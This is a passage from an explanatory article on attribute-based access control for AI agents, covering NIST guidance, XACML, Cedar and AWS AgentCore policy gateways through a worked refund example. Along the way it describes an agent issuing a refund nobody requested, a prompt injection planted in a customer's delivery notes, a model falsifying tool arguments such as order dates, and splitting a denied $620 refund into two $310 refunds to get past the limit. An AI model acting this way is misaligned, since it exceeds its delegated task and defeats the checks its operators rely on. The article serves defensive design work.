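# Attribute-based access control for software agents: why satisfied policies can approve unwanted actions

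## What attribute-based access control is and what changes when software asks

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) permits or denies a request to a computer system by comparing attributes of the requester, the thing requested and the circumstances with written rules. Suppose a retailer uses an AI program as a support agent. The retailer's policy lets support agents refund orders in their own region, up to $500 each, from 9:00 to 17:00, unless the order is flagged for fraud review. At 14:10 an employee asks the agent to find out why a customer's parcel is late and write the customer a reply. The agent looks up the order, drafts an apology and also tries to refund the customer $180. The order is in the agent's region and isn't flagged, and the amount and time are within the limits, so the system approves the refund even though nobody asked for one.

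Access control, also known as authorization, is the decision to permit or deny such a request. It comes after authentication, which establishes who or what is asking. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the main terms. The subject is the person or program that makes the request. The resource, which the guide mostly calls the object, is what the request acts on, and the operation is what the subject wants to do to it, such as read, edit, delete or, in this case, refund. An attribute is a characteristic stored as a name and a value, such as "region = west". An environment condition is a circumstance independent of both subject and resource, such as the time of day or the current threat level.

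The refund policy breaks down as follows.

| Condition | What the rule compares | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A support agent | role = support | subject |
| In its own region | agent's region = order's region | subject and resource |
| At most $500 | refund amount ≤ 500 | operation |
| From 9:00 to 17:00 | current time | environment |
| No fraud review | fraud flag = no | resource |

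The $500 limit fits the NIST scheme least well. The guide's abstract mentions attributes of the requested operation, but the guide later says that operations have none, because the only one would be "operation = read", which is redundant. That reasoning works for reading and deleting, but a refund also has an amount, which must be an attribute of something for the policy to check it against the limit. XACML, a policy language that Hu and colleagues cite as consistent with ABAC, allows actions to have attributes, and the table follows that usage.

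Least privilege, another principle in the field, means that a subject should hold only the permissions its work requires. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* gives the example of an acquisition specialist with access to several document repositories. An agent that summarises files in one of them for the specialist may need to read a single dataset, and has no obvious need to change records or query unrelated systems. Similarly, the agent with the late parcel needed only to look up one order and send one message. The refund policy allowed it to do more because whoever wrote the policy was covering a whole job, while the employee at 14:10 was delegating one task within that job.

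### From lists and roles to attributes

Access control of this kind goes back to US defence systems of the 1960s and 1970s. As networks grew, administrators came to rely on access control lists, which record the identities that may use each resource. A list version of the refund policy would attach to every order the names of the staff who may refund it. Somebody has to check the region and the policy's other conditions before adding a name, and the name then stays until somebody removes it. If an order is flagged for fraud on Tuesday, the names that were on its list on Monday are still there. Hu and colleagues note that when owners fail to remove old entries, users accumulate privileges over time.

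Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles and roles to people. The retailer would create a role for western support staff, give it permission to refund western orders, and assign people to it. This made central management practical for large organisations. It suits permissions that follow from a person's job, but works poorly when permissions depend on other conditions. A company with four regions, two refund limits and three shifts would need 24 roles to cover every combination, a problem usually called role explosion. Even those roles would not account for the fraud flag, which belongs to the order.

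Hu and colleagues call access control lists and roles "in some ways special cases of ABAC", because a list tests only identity and a role-based system tests only role. An ABAC policy can test both, along with any other attributes, in a single logical expression. The policy is evaluated when the request arrives, whereas a list records a decision someone made earlier.

The US government adopted ABAC largely to share information between organisations. In November 2009 the Federal Chief Information Officers Council published a roadmap that steered agencies towards evaluating attributes, and the second version, in December 2011, recommended ABAC by name. No comprehensive federal document defined ABAC until January 2014, when NIST published the guide, Special Publication 800-162, which it last updated in August 2019.

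The first attraction of ABAC is that it admits requesters whom nobody listed in advance, which helps when organisations share resources with each other. The guide's example is a hospital rule that lets all nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients. A nurse who joins next month gets access once she has the right attributes, and nobody has to edit the rule or the records. This also suits AI agents, which companies often start for a short job and then discard.

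The other advantage is that decisions change when attribute values change. If a fraud analyst flags an order at 14:00, a refund request at 14:01 fails, with no change to the policy. But somebody has to define each attribute, assign its values and keep them current. Hu and colleagues also warn that an organisation can lose accountability if it decides by attributes and keeps no record of which subject made which request. They write that only the rule language and "the richness of the available attributes" limit what a policy can express. None of the refund policy's five conditions concerns why the agent wants to make the refund.

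### What an agent does with a permission

NIST's account of ABAC included programs from the start. Hu and colleagues allow the subject to be a "non-person entity", such as an autonomous service or an application, and hold that every operation by a computer must be on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority for it. Suppose the retailer also runs a nightly job that refunds orders cancelled before dispatch. ABAC handles this easily. The job receives attributes as an employee would, and anyone who wants to know what it will do with its refund permission can read the code.

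Reading an agent's code settles much less. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that chooses its own steps and calls tools to complete a task. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that takes in instructions, gathers further context from other resources, processes the results, possibly acts, and returns a response. It may go back for more context many times before it finishes. The model only produces text. When that text names a tool and its arguments, such as a refund of $180 on order 48213, the software around the model sends the request. Each such request is a tool call, and a run is one execution of the agent on one task, from the user's request to the end. The late-parcel run might consist of four calls (read the order, read the courier's record, refund,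 send the message), and a system that checks them one by one has no built-in way to link them.

In a conventional system such as the nightly job, programmers fix in code which component calls which, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. An agent decides its sequence of steps while running, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read. Two routes to the same goal can also need different permissions. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records can process them locally or disclose them to another party by sending them to a hosted service. Both routes produce the report the user asked for, but permission to read the records does not include permission to share them.

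So an administrator can infer less about an agent's next action from its role than about a fixed program's. Human staff choose their own steps too, and companies have given them broad roles for decades, but those companies also rely on employees' sense of what the job calls for and on the modest number of things one person can do in an afternoon. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, notes that agents can far exceed human speed and scale, and that with broad instructions they may unpredictably try several paths to a goal. If they also have broad access, they can do damage as serious as deleting whole datasets.

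This makes least privilege hard to apply. Booth and colleagues treat it as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. Permissions that are too narrow stop the agent from following up what it discovers, while permissions wide enough for every plausible discovery will also cover some refunds that nobody wanted. Asking a person to approve each unexpected step is the obvious solution, but it quickly becomes less effective. NIST warns that an agent that asks too many questions trains its user to click "allow" without reading, and compares this to attackers sending login prompts repeatedly until the victim taps "approve".

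### Instructions from the wrong place

Other people can also steer an agent through the text it reads. Prompt injection is text planted in that data to be taken as an instruction. Suppose the customer has typed into the delivery notes of order 48213 that support must refund $180 on any late parcel before replying. The agent opens the notes to check the address, and its next tool call is a refund. The attack is possible because the employee's request and the customer's note reach the model as text in the same context. Zhou and Zhang point out that a document can supply facts and properly influence what the agent does without having any authority to approve an action, a distinction the model may miss.

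Organisations that wrote to NIST about agent security in March 2026 broadly agreed that this is the leading threat, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Some filings cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time. Several respondents, including the security company CrowdStrike, wanted at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. An ABAC policy can serve as one, since the same attributes produce the same decision whatever the model has read. The policy would have blocked the refund if the planted note had specified $900, but it still permits a refund of $180.

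### Purpose, request and stated reason

Nobody at the company had given the refund a purpose. A purpose is easy to confuse with related ideas, such as the request itself. The employee asked the agent to find out why the parcel was late and write to the customer. The purpose of the run was the outcome the employee wanted from that request, which was for the customer to know what had happened. Reading the courier's record served that purpose. The refund served a different one, which in the version with the planted note was the customer's own.

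A request usually leaves out part of the purpose behind it. If the employee had written "sort out this complaint", they might well have wanted that to include a refund, but no one could tell from the wording alone.

The agent's stated reason is text the model produces to account for a call, such as "goodwill refund for late delivery". It may be accurate, it may be plausible but have little connection to what led to the call, or it may paraphrase the planted note. A system can store and test the request and the stated reason, but someone has to infer the purpose.

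Official work on agents has started to touch on these distinctions. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. They use the term "super intelligence" (SI) where earlier documents have AI, as a September executive order requires of federal agencies. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, an "SI control incident" involves significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies or controls, including implicit ones that mark out the intended task. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. By that definition the refund that the agent came up with unprompted is uninstructed, and the refund that followed the planted note is instructed, although every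 attribute in the refund policy has the same value in both cases. (Whether $180 counts as significant is another matter.)

NIST's work on agent authorization is still at the stage of principles. In its February concept paper, NIST asked, among other things, how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and it listed Next Generation Access Control, an attribute-based standard, as suitable for agents. The paper drew more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October, sets out ten tenets that draw on those responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the tenets call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and that NIST concedes current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. A practice guide with worked implementations is to follow. NCCoE's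 project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments.

Another tenet is to keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. The retailer's system already does this. The agent decided to try a refund, a policy outside the model permitted it, and the customer received $180.

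## How a policy engine turns attributes into a decision

Several components handled the single tool call for the $180 refund on order 48213 before the customer received any money. A policy enforcement point intercepts each request, a policy decision point evaluates the policy and returns a decision, and the enforcement point carries it out. Because the two are separate, the retailer can write its refund policy once and apply it to the agent, the staff website and the call-centre software. The standards body OASIS divides the whole process into 14 steps in its specification of the XACML policy language, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017).

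### One refund, step by step

Before any request arrives, an administrator writes the refund policy and makes it available to the decision point. At 14:10 the agent's software sends its call to refund $180 on order 48213, and the enforcement point holds the call before it reaches the payment system.

The enforcement point passes the request to a context handler, which translates it into a standard form. A web server and an email program describe requests differently, so without the translation someone would have to write the same policy separately for each.

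The tool call contains the operation, the amount and the order number, which isn't enough to apply the policy. The decision point requests the other attributes from the context handler, which fetches them from policy information points, the OASIS term for sources of attribute values. Here the staff directory supplies the agent's role and region, and the order database supplies the order's region and fraud flag. The context handler supplies the time unless the enforcement point has put one in the request. In that case OASIS requires the context handler to use the time in the request, so an enforcement point that copied it from the agent's message would let the agent choose the time used in the decision.

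The decision point does not recheck a value after testing it, so if a fraud analyst flags the order just after the test, the refund still goes through.

Next the decision point finds the policies that apply. An XACML policy has a target, which is a test for whether the policy covers a request. If the refund policy's target is "operation = refund", and the company's policies on passwords and stock levels have targets that a refund request doesn't match, the decision point needs only the refund policy. It evaluates the conditions of that policy's rules, combines the results into one decision and returns it. The context handler translates the decision back for the enforcement point, which either forwards the refund to the payment system or refuses it.

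A decision can also come with an obligation, an action the enforcement point must take when enforcing it. In an example from OASIS, a physician may write to a patient's medical record provided that the patient gets an email. The retailer could add an obligation to email a supervisor about every refund. An enforcement point that can't interpret or carry out an obligation must refuse the request, even if the decision was Permit. XACML has no standard list of obligations, so the policy writer and the developer of the enforcement point have to agree on what "email a supervisor" involves. With that obligation, a supervisor would have learned of the $180 refund, but the email would not have stopped it.

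### The decision as a function

For any given policy, the decision point computes a function:

*decision = f(s, r, o, e)*

Here *s*, *r*, *o* and *e* are the attribute values of the subject, resource, operation and environment, respectively. In the late-parcel case, *s* is "role = support, region = west", *r* is "region = west, fraud flag = no", *o* is "refund, $180" and *e* is "14:10". For these values, the function returns Permit.

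The four inputs don't include the employee's message to the agent or anything the agent did earlier in the run. To change the result, somebody has to change an attribute value or replace *f* by changing the policy.

The refund policy needs only two rules. The permit rule has the effect Permit, and its condition is

*s.role = support* and *s.region = r.region* and *o.amount ≤ 500* and *9:00 ≤ e.time ≤ 17:00*.

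The fraud rule has the effect Deny and the condition *r.fraud flag = yes*. Neither rule needs a condition about refunds, because the policy's target already limits the policy to them.

### Four possible results

In XACML, a rule or a policy can return Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate. If a rule's condition is true, the rule returns its effect, which is either Permit or Deny. If the condition is false, the rule returns NotApplicable, so a refund that fails the permit rule is not denied by that rule, which has no bearing on the decision. Indeterminate means that an error prevented evaluation, for example because the order database timed out.

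Suppose three requests arrive at 14:00 from a support agent in the order's region, and the policy denies a request if any of its rules returns Deny.

| Request | Permit rule | Fraud rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120, no fraud flag | Permit | NotApplicable | Permit |
| $120, fraud flag | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| $620, no fraud flag | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable |

The policy neither permits nor forbids the $620 refund, so whether it goes through depends on the enforcement point. OASIS describes a deny-biased enforcement point, which refuses everything except an explicit Permit, and a permit-biased one, which allows everything except an explicit Deny and so would allow the refund. For the basic type, OASIS leaves the behaviour undefined for both NotApplicable and Indeterminate.

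Many web servers use permit bias, serving any page that no rule restricts. OASIS warns that this is safe only if the rules recognise every way of writing the same request. For instance, a web address can represent the letter "p" as "%70", so a rule that blocks "/private" may fail to match "/%70rivate". The result is then NotApplicable, and the server sends the private page. With deny bias, the same mistake in matching a permit rule refuses someone who should have been admitted, and that person will probably complain.

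### Combining algorithms

A combining algorithm turns the results of several rules into one decision. Deny-overrides, the method behind the three decisions above, returns Deny if any rule returns Deny. Permit-overrides gives the same priority to Permit. First-applicable goes through the rules in their written order and stops at the first one that returns something other than NotApplicable. For the $120 refund on the flagged order, the choice of algorithm settles the matter:

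| Combining algorithm | Decision on $120, fraud flag |
|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny |
| Permit-overrides | Permit |
| First-applicable, fraud rule written first | Deny |
| First-applicable, permit rule written first | Permit |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit |

The attributes and the two rules are the same in every row. To tell whether the fraud flag has any effect, a reviewer also has to check the combining algorithm and, if it is first-applicable, the order of the rules.

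Deny-unless-permit, another standard algorithm, is less strict than its name suggests. It returns Permit if any rule does and Deny otherwise, so the fraud rule has no effect. It guarantees a plain Permit or Deny, and OASIS suggests it for the outermost level of a set of policies. The retailer could combine its two rules with deny-overrides and place the result inside an outer policy that uses deny-unless-permit. The flagged refund would still produce Deny, and the $620 refund would now produce Deny too.

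OASIS recommends turning NotApplicable into Deny with a catch-all policy. A third rule that denies everything can do this if it comes last under first-applicable, because the engine reaches it only if no earlier rule has applied. Under deny-overrides, the same rule would refuse every refund.

Combining results is harder when a rule can't be evaluated because of an error. Suppose the order database times out while the context handler is fetching the fraud flag for a $120 refund. The fraud rule can't finish, but it could only have returned Deny or NotApplicable, so the decision point records a possible Deny, which OASIS writes as Indeterminate{D}. Under deny-overrides, that possible Deny is enough to prevent a Permit, so the combined result is Indeterminate and a deny-biased enforcement point refuses the refund. Under permit-overrides, the permit rule determines the result and the refund goes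 through. The result can be different if the flag is missing but no error occurs.

### XACML, ACAL and Cedar

XACML 3.0 became an OASIS standard in January 2013. A policy can do arithmetic on attributes, test whether two sets overlap, and define its own categories of attribute or its own combining algorithm. The language is also verbose, because every rule is written as nested XML elements. OASIS's introductory example takes 39 lines for a policy with one rule, which lets anyone with an email address at a certain company perform any action on any resource.

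OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a committee draft of 18 February 2026, succeeds XACML 3.0. It separates the model from the notation, so people can write policies in JSON or YAML as well as XML. The XML form keeps the old name in OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026), where the introductory example takes 25 lines.

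ACAL also simplifies the structure. XACML 3.0 allows targets in both rules and policies, groups policies in a separate construct called a policy set, and has separate collections of combining algorithms for rules and policies. ACAL removes targets from rules, merges policies with policy sets, and keeps a single collection of algorithms. The four results and the algorithms in the table above remain, so the refund policy would produce the same decisions.

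Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers policy writers fewer choices. *How We Built Cedar* divides a policy into three parts. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) names them as the effect (permit or forbid), the scope (which principal, action and resource the policy covers) and the conditions. "Principal" is Cedar's word for the subject, and "action" its word for the operation. Each Cedar policy is roughly what XACML calls a rule. The refund policy might look like this, with the time as a four-digit number:

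```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when {
  principal.role == "support" &&
  principal.region == resource.region &&
  context.amount <= 500 &&
  context.time >= 900 && context.time <= 1700
};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { resource.fraudFlag };
```

Cedar has a fixed combining algorithm, and the order of the policies doesn't matter. If any forbid policy matches the request, the decision is Deny. If no forbid policy matches and at least one permit policy does, the decision is Allow. If nothing matches, the decision is Deny, which is called default deny. For the three refunds, this gives Allow for the $120 refund without a flag and Deny for both the $120 refund with a flag and the $620 refund, just as the nested XACML arrangement would.

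The two languages handle errors differently. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine skips any policy whose evaluation produces an error and reports the error separately. A faulty permit policy therefore grants nothing, which is safe. But if the forbid policy produces an error because the order has no fraudFlag attribute, the engine skips it too, and the permit policy is enough to allow the refund.

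Cedar's designers also left out features that would make policies hard to analyse. The language has no loops, and evaluating a policy can't change any stored data. These limits let a program translate a set of policies into logical formulas and prove properties that hold for every possible request. *Cedar* (2024) gives the example of proving that a reorganised set of policies permits exactly what the old one did. The paper also compares Cedar with two other open-source languages, OpenFGA and Rego, and finds that Cedar is much faster. Speed is useful for agents because every tool call has to wait for a decision.

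### A policy engine in front of an agent's tools

Cedar is the basis of Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service that checks agents' tool calls. AWS announced its full release on 3 March 2026 in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. The enforcement point is a gateway between the agent and its tools. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, Liana Hadarean and Jean-Baptiste Tristan explain why it is there. Other software has to send the model's calls, so a company can put a check at that point that the model can't switch off, as long as every call goes through the gateway.

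The gateway receives each refund call with a token. The token is a signed statement from the login system, with claims such as a user ID, a username and a role. The call contains a tool's name and arguments, such as an order number and an amount. AWS's *Policy Overview* shows how the gateway turns these into a Cedar request. The user ID becomes the principal, and the remaining claims become tags on it that policies can test. The tool's name becomes the action, and its arguments become the context. In AWS's examples, the user is sometimes a person called John and sometimes "refund-agent", so the principal can be an employee or the agent itself, depending on whose token the agent presents.

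The resource in this request is the gateway, and the order appears only as a number among the arguments. The Cedar version of the refund policy above would need changes, because it reads the region and the fraud flag from the resource.

| Value the refund policy needs | Where the gateway finds it | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's role | token | login system |
| Agent's region | token, if the login system includes it | login system |
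| Refund amount | argument of the tool call | model |
| Time | policy engine's clock | policy engine |
| Order's region | not in the token or call | (nothing yet) |
| Fraud flag | not in the token or call | (nothing yet) |

Hadarean and Tristan stress that the model can't alter a claim in the token but writes the arguments itself. Its control over the amount does little harm because the tool pays out the same figure the policy tested, so a model that writes 450 can refund only $450.

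Facts about the order, however, can come from the model. One of their example policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and it takes that date from the tool's arguments. If the model supplied last week's date for an order from last year, the request would pass unless the tool or another component checked the date. A fraud flag among the arguments would have the same weakness, because the model requesting the refund would also supply the flag.

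The retailer can work around this with an interceptor, a function it writes that runs inside the gateway. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, explains that the gateway runs the interceptor before it evaluates the Cedar policy, so the interceptor can add information for the policy to test. It could look up order 48213 in the database and add the region and the fraud flag. The interceptor would then act as XACML's context handler, and the database as the policy information point.

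AWS supports time conditions only in Coordinated Universal Time and doesn't convert between time zones. If the retailer is somewhere with daylight saving time, somebody has to rewrite "9:00 to 17:00" twice a year. It's also easy to make small mistakes in a condition. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a rule for refunds of "$500 or less" but tests whether the amount is below 500, which would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

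An argument can also contain the agent's stated reason. In AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, a sample refund call includes the text "Defective product" alongside the order number and the amount.

The policies also affect which tools the agent learns about. When an agent asks the gateway for a list of tools, the gateway leaves out any tool that the policies would never let this user call. The refund tool stays on the late-parcel agent's list because the policies would allow some refunds by that agent. However, the policies apply only to tools. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to the gateway, also lets agents fetch prompts and data called "resources", and the gateway always allows both. If the retailer published its order records as resources, the agent could read them without any policy check.

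AWS lets companies test a policy before enforcing it. In log-only mode, the engine records what it would have decided on every call but refuses nothing. The retailer could run the refund policy this way for a week and look for legitimate refunds that the policy would have blocked. The $180 refund would appear in that log as an Allow.

Once enforcement is on, a refused agent receives an error message as the result of its tool call. For the $620 refund, the message would be that no policy applies and the gateway has denied the request by default. The model processes this like any other result and may try something else, such as two refunds of $310. Both would go through, because standard Cedar policies can test only the current request. AWS has since added policies, described in its *Temporal policies*, that can also test earlier events in the same session. One of these could keep a running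 total of the agent's refunds and refuse the second $310, which would make the session's history a fifth input to the decision function.

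## How rules interact as a policy grows

Anyone can check the refund policy's two rules in a few minutes. But as successive managers add rules over a few years, the retailer's refunds might come to depend on 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the parcel is late or the customer belongs to the loyalty scheme. Those attributes have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. At one second per combination, a reviewer would need about 12 days without a break to check them all, and a 21st attribute would double that time. If each of the 20 attributes could also be missing, there would be 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion.

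People review a policy by reading its rules one at a time. This catches rules that are wrong by themselves but tends to miss wrong decisions that come from several reasonable rules together, or from a reasonable rule applied to bad data.

### Overlapping permits and cancelled exceptions

In December the retailer promises quick refunds on late parcels. A manager adds a rule that lets support agents refund up to $200 on any late order, assuming that the existing limits on region and hours still apply. They don't. A request has to satisfy only one permit rule, so under deny-overrides the policy now permits a refund if

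*(original conditions or late-parcel conditions) and no fraud flag*.

An agent in the western region can now refund $180 on a late eastern order at 3:00 a.m. The manager could reread the new rule many times without noticing the problem, because the condition it lacks is in another rule.

Overlap can also make a rule useless. If the retailer wants new staff to refund at most $100, somebody may add a permit rule for new staff with that limit. But new staff are also support agents, so they can still refund $500 under the original rule. To lower their limit, the retailer has to change the original rule or add a rule that denies new staff refunds over $100. According to Cedar's documentation, one advantage of forbid policies is that readers can understand each one without knowing the current or future permit policies. A limit inside a permit policy doesn't have this advantage, because another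 permit policy may allow what the limit excludes.

Exceptions cause a different problem. Fraud analysts sometimes clear a customer and want to refund an order before its flag comes off, so an administrator adds a permit rule for them. The new rule has no effect under deny-overrides, since the fraud rule still returns Deny. When the analysts complain, the administrator switches the combining algorithm to permit-overrides. Their refunds now go through, but so do all support agents' refunds within the ordinary limits, even on flagged orders. The fraud rule is still in the policy, unchanged, but it can no longer stop a refund that any permit rule allows. A similar problem can occur under first-applicable. If the late-parcel rule is above the fraud rule, the engine stops at the late-parcel rule when it applies and doesn't check the fraud flag.

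Writing the exception into the fraud rule would have been safer. The rule would then deny refunds on flagged orders unless the agent is a fraud analyst. But OASIS advises caution with rules that depend on something not being true, partly because the group they refer to can change. In its example, everyone in an engineering department may change source code except secretaries. The department merges with another whose secretaries are called administrative assistants, and they unintentionally gain access to the code. The retailer would have this problem if it bought a competitor whose database marks suspicious orders "on hold" and has no fraud flag. According to OASIS, such problems are easy to avoid when one person administers every policy, but need explicit safeguards when several people do.

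### Stale attributes

An unchanged policy can also start giving wrong decisions because the attribute values it uses are out of date. Suppose the engine reads the fraud flag from a copy of the order database that refreshes every 15 minutes. The copy refreshes at 14:00, an analyst flags order 48213 at 14:02, and at 14:10 the engine reads "no" and permits the $180 refund. The engine can't distinguish an old "no" from a current one unless the database supplies the time of the last refresh and someone has written a rule to test it.

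The subject's attributes can become outdated too. An employee who moves from support to the warehouse at noon may still have a login token from 9:00 with "role = support" in it. OASIS warns that an attacker can also cause a decision based on out-of-date information by recording a legitimate message between two components and resending it later. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can resend a message they can't read.

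Long agent runs add another delay, between the decision and the action. Zhou and Zhang point out that a workflow can outlast the conditions under which somebody approved an action. A changed contact or a withdrawn approval then invalidates a message already in the queue. If the retailer's payment system collects refunds and pays them at midnight, a Permit from 14:10 takes effect almost ten hours later. Checking the current flag at 14:10 doesn't help if the analyst flags the order at 16:00. The payment system would have to request a new decision just before it pays.

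### A missing fraud flag

Some orders may have no fraud flag at all, perhaps because they came from another shop's database. Most people would probably read the English rule "unless the order is flagged for fraud review" as covering only orders that somebody has flagged, so they would allow a $120 refund at 14:00 on an order with no flag if it met every other condition. A fraud team might prefer to refuse the refund until somebody has checked the order. In the policy languages, the outcome depends on details that a manager is unlikely to see.

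An XACML attribute can have several values, so when a rule refers to an attribute, the engine collects the matching values into what OASIS calls a bag. If no values match, the result is Indeterminate when the MustBePresent setting is true and an empty bag when it is false, which is the default.

The effect of an empty bag depends on the function the writer chose. If the fraud rule tests whether "yes" is in the bag, the test returns False, the rule returns NotApplicable, and deny-overrides returns Permit. If the rule first extracts the flag's value, the empty bag causes an error because the extraction function requires exactly one value.

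An error from the extraction function or MustBePresent has the same effect as the database timeout in the previous section. The fraud rule returns Indeterminate{D}, the decision is Indeterminate, and the enforcement point's bias determines whether the refund goes through.

Cedar allows the refund because its engine skips a forbid policy that produces an error. The source code of Cedar 4.11.0 has only this one way of handling errors, with a comment that the developers debated others. One Cloud Please describes a similar case, in which a forbid policy is meant to block connections to an admin endpoint unless a value named viaAdminNetwork is true. For connections from elsewhere, the application omits the value instead of setting it to false. The forbid policy then produces an error on the connections it was meant to block, so Cedar allows them.

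Cedar's documentation explains the choice. If any error caused a denial, an application that worked well with 100 policies could start refusing every request because of a mistake in the 101st. The engine returns any errors with its decision, so an application can check them and refuse the request itself. The retailer would have to build that check into its enforcement point, and a developer who reads only "Allow" will miss the error.

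Cedar also has a validator, which compares policies with a schema, a description of the attributes each type of thing has. If the schema lists the fraud flag as optional, *Cedar* explains, the validator rejects any policy that reads the flag without first checking that it exists. The obvious repair is to replace the condition with `resource has fraudFlag && resource.fraudFlag`. The policy now passes validation and never produces an error. If the flag is missing, the condition is simply false, and the refund still goes through. To refuse it, the writer has to turn the test around:

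```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless { resource has fraudFlag && !resource.fraudFlag };
```

This forbids every refund unless the order has a flag and the flag is false. The outcomes for the $120 refund compare as follows.

| How the fraud rule treats the flag | Result of the fraud rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| XACML, tests for "yes", MustBePresent false | NotApplicable | Permit |
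| XACML, tests for "yes", MustBePresent true | Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate |
| Cedar, reads the flag directly | error, skipped | Allow |
| Cedar, forbids if the flag exists and is true | false | Allow |
| Cedar, forbids unless the flag exists and is false | true | Deny |

All five are plausible translations of the same English condition. The two languages differ less than their error handling suggests, since each can produce either outcome for the customer. Under XACML's default setting, a simple test for "yes" gives the same result as in Cedar. Whether the rule tests for a bad value or a good one matters more. A rule that denies a refund when it finds a bad value does nothing when the value is missing. A permit rule that requires "fraud check = cleared" would refuse the refund in that case under either language. It would also refuse many legitimate refunds if the retailer's records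 were incomplete, though staff would at least notice and report those.

Attributes can also be missing because somebody withheld them. OASIS gives the example of a policy that permits access unless the subject is a credit risk. The subject may be able to hide that attribute through privacy settings, or somebody could deliberately take the server that stores it offline. With agents, an attribute can be left out without anyone planning it. If the fraud flag were an optional argument of the refund tool, the model could omit it from the call.

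XACML allows the decision point to list the attributes it lacked, so that the enforcement point can add them and try again. The OASIS standard also allows the decision point to withhold the list for security reasons. That seems wise for agents, because an agent told that the fraud flag is missing might well fill in "no" and resend the call.

### What policy analysis can prove

Nobody can check a million combinations by hand, so researchers have built programs that check them by analyzing the rules. Margrave, an early tool by Fisler and colleagues, performed change-impact analysis, which compares two versions of a policy and finds the requests whose decisions differ. For the December change, such an analysis would show that late orders up to $200 had gone from NotApplicable to Permit in other regions and outside working hours. Margrave represented policies as decision diagrams, graphs that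 test one attribute at each branch and end in a decision. According to *Cedar*, it handled only a limited part of XACML. A tool by Hughes and Bultan covered a different part of the language, but it could miss real problems and report false ones.

Cedar's analysis relies on a solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. To find out whether the December change gave anyone new access, a tool translates the old and new policies into formulas and has the solver search for a request *x* with

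*new(x) = Allow and old(x) = Deny*.

If the solver shows that no such *x* exists, the new policies allow nothing the old ones denied, for any request that fits the schema. If it finds one, the tool turns it into a concrete example, such as a western agent refunding $180 on an eastern order at 3:00. The manager can judge that example without reading formulas.

The paper shows this on TinyTodo, a sample application for sharing to-do lists. One policy lets every user create lists and see the ones they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. A developer simplifies the policies by moving the exception for interns into the first one. The analysis finds that this change stops an intern called Aaron from seeing his own lists, because the new condition applies to seeing lists as well as creating them.

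Such checks are fast. In tests on three sample applications, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average for correct rewrites. Incorrect ones took longer, up to about 134 milliseconds.

An analysis tool can have bugs as well, and a bug in the translation could make it report a false proof. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, addressed this by proving the translation itself correct in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The work took 158 hours for the program and 505 for the proofs. Torlak then used it to verify five analyses from an AWS service, which took one more working day:

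| Analysis | What it proves when it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Denies all | the policies allow no request |
| Allows all | the policies allow every request |
| Implies | the second set allows everything the first does |
| Equivalent | both sets allow the same requests |
| Disjoint | no request is allowed by both sets |

The proofs assume that the solver is correct and that the data fits the schema. If the schema lists the fraud flag as optional, the solver checks orders without one and can find the unwanted refund that the policy approves. But if the schema lists the flag as required and the real database sometimes omits it, the solver never checks orders without the flag, and the proof doesn't apply to them.

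Torlak also ran a demonstration tool on eight sample applications that Cedar's developers had published. It found redundant policies or unintended overlaps in three of them, a fairly high rate for examples that experts wrote to teach the language. The largest application had 15 policies and needed 448 queries, which took seven seconds. Five of the eight had seven policies or fewer, so these figures are weak evidence about a company with thousands of policies. An older AWS tool, Zelkova, does run at that sort of scale, answering about a billion queries a day, but it analyses a much simpler language and can report problems that couldn't occur.

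AWS released its Cedar analysis tools as open source in June 2025 and says they can find new, unintended permissions. The solver finds the new permissions, but a person has to decide whether anyone intended them. The retailer can only prove properties that somebody has written down. For example, to prove that no agent can refund more than $500, it could write a second policy that permits every refund up to $500. It could then use the "implies" analysis to check that this policy allows everything the real one does. It could do the same for regions and fraud flags. The original refund policy would pass all of these checks and still permit the $180 refund that the employee never asked for. A property that ruled out this refund would have to refer to what the employee wanted, which none of the attributes describe.

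### From English to rules

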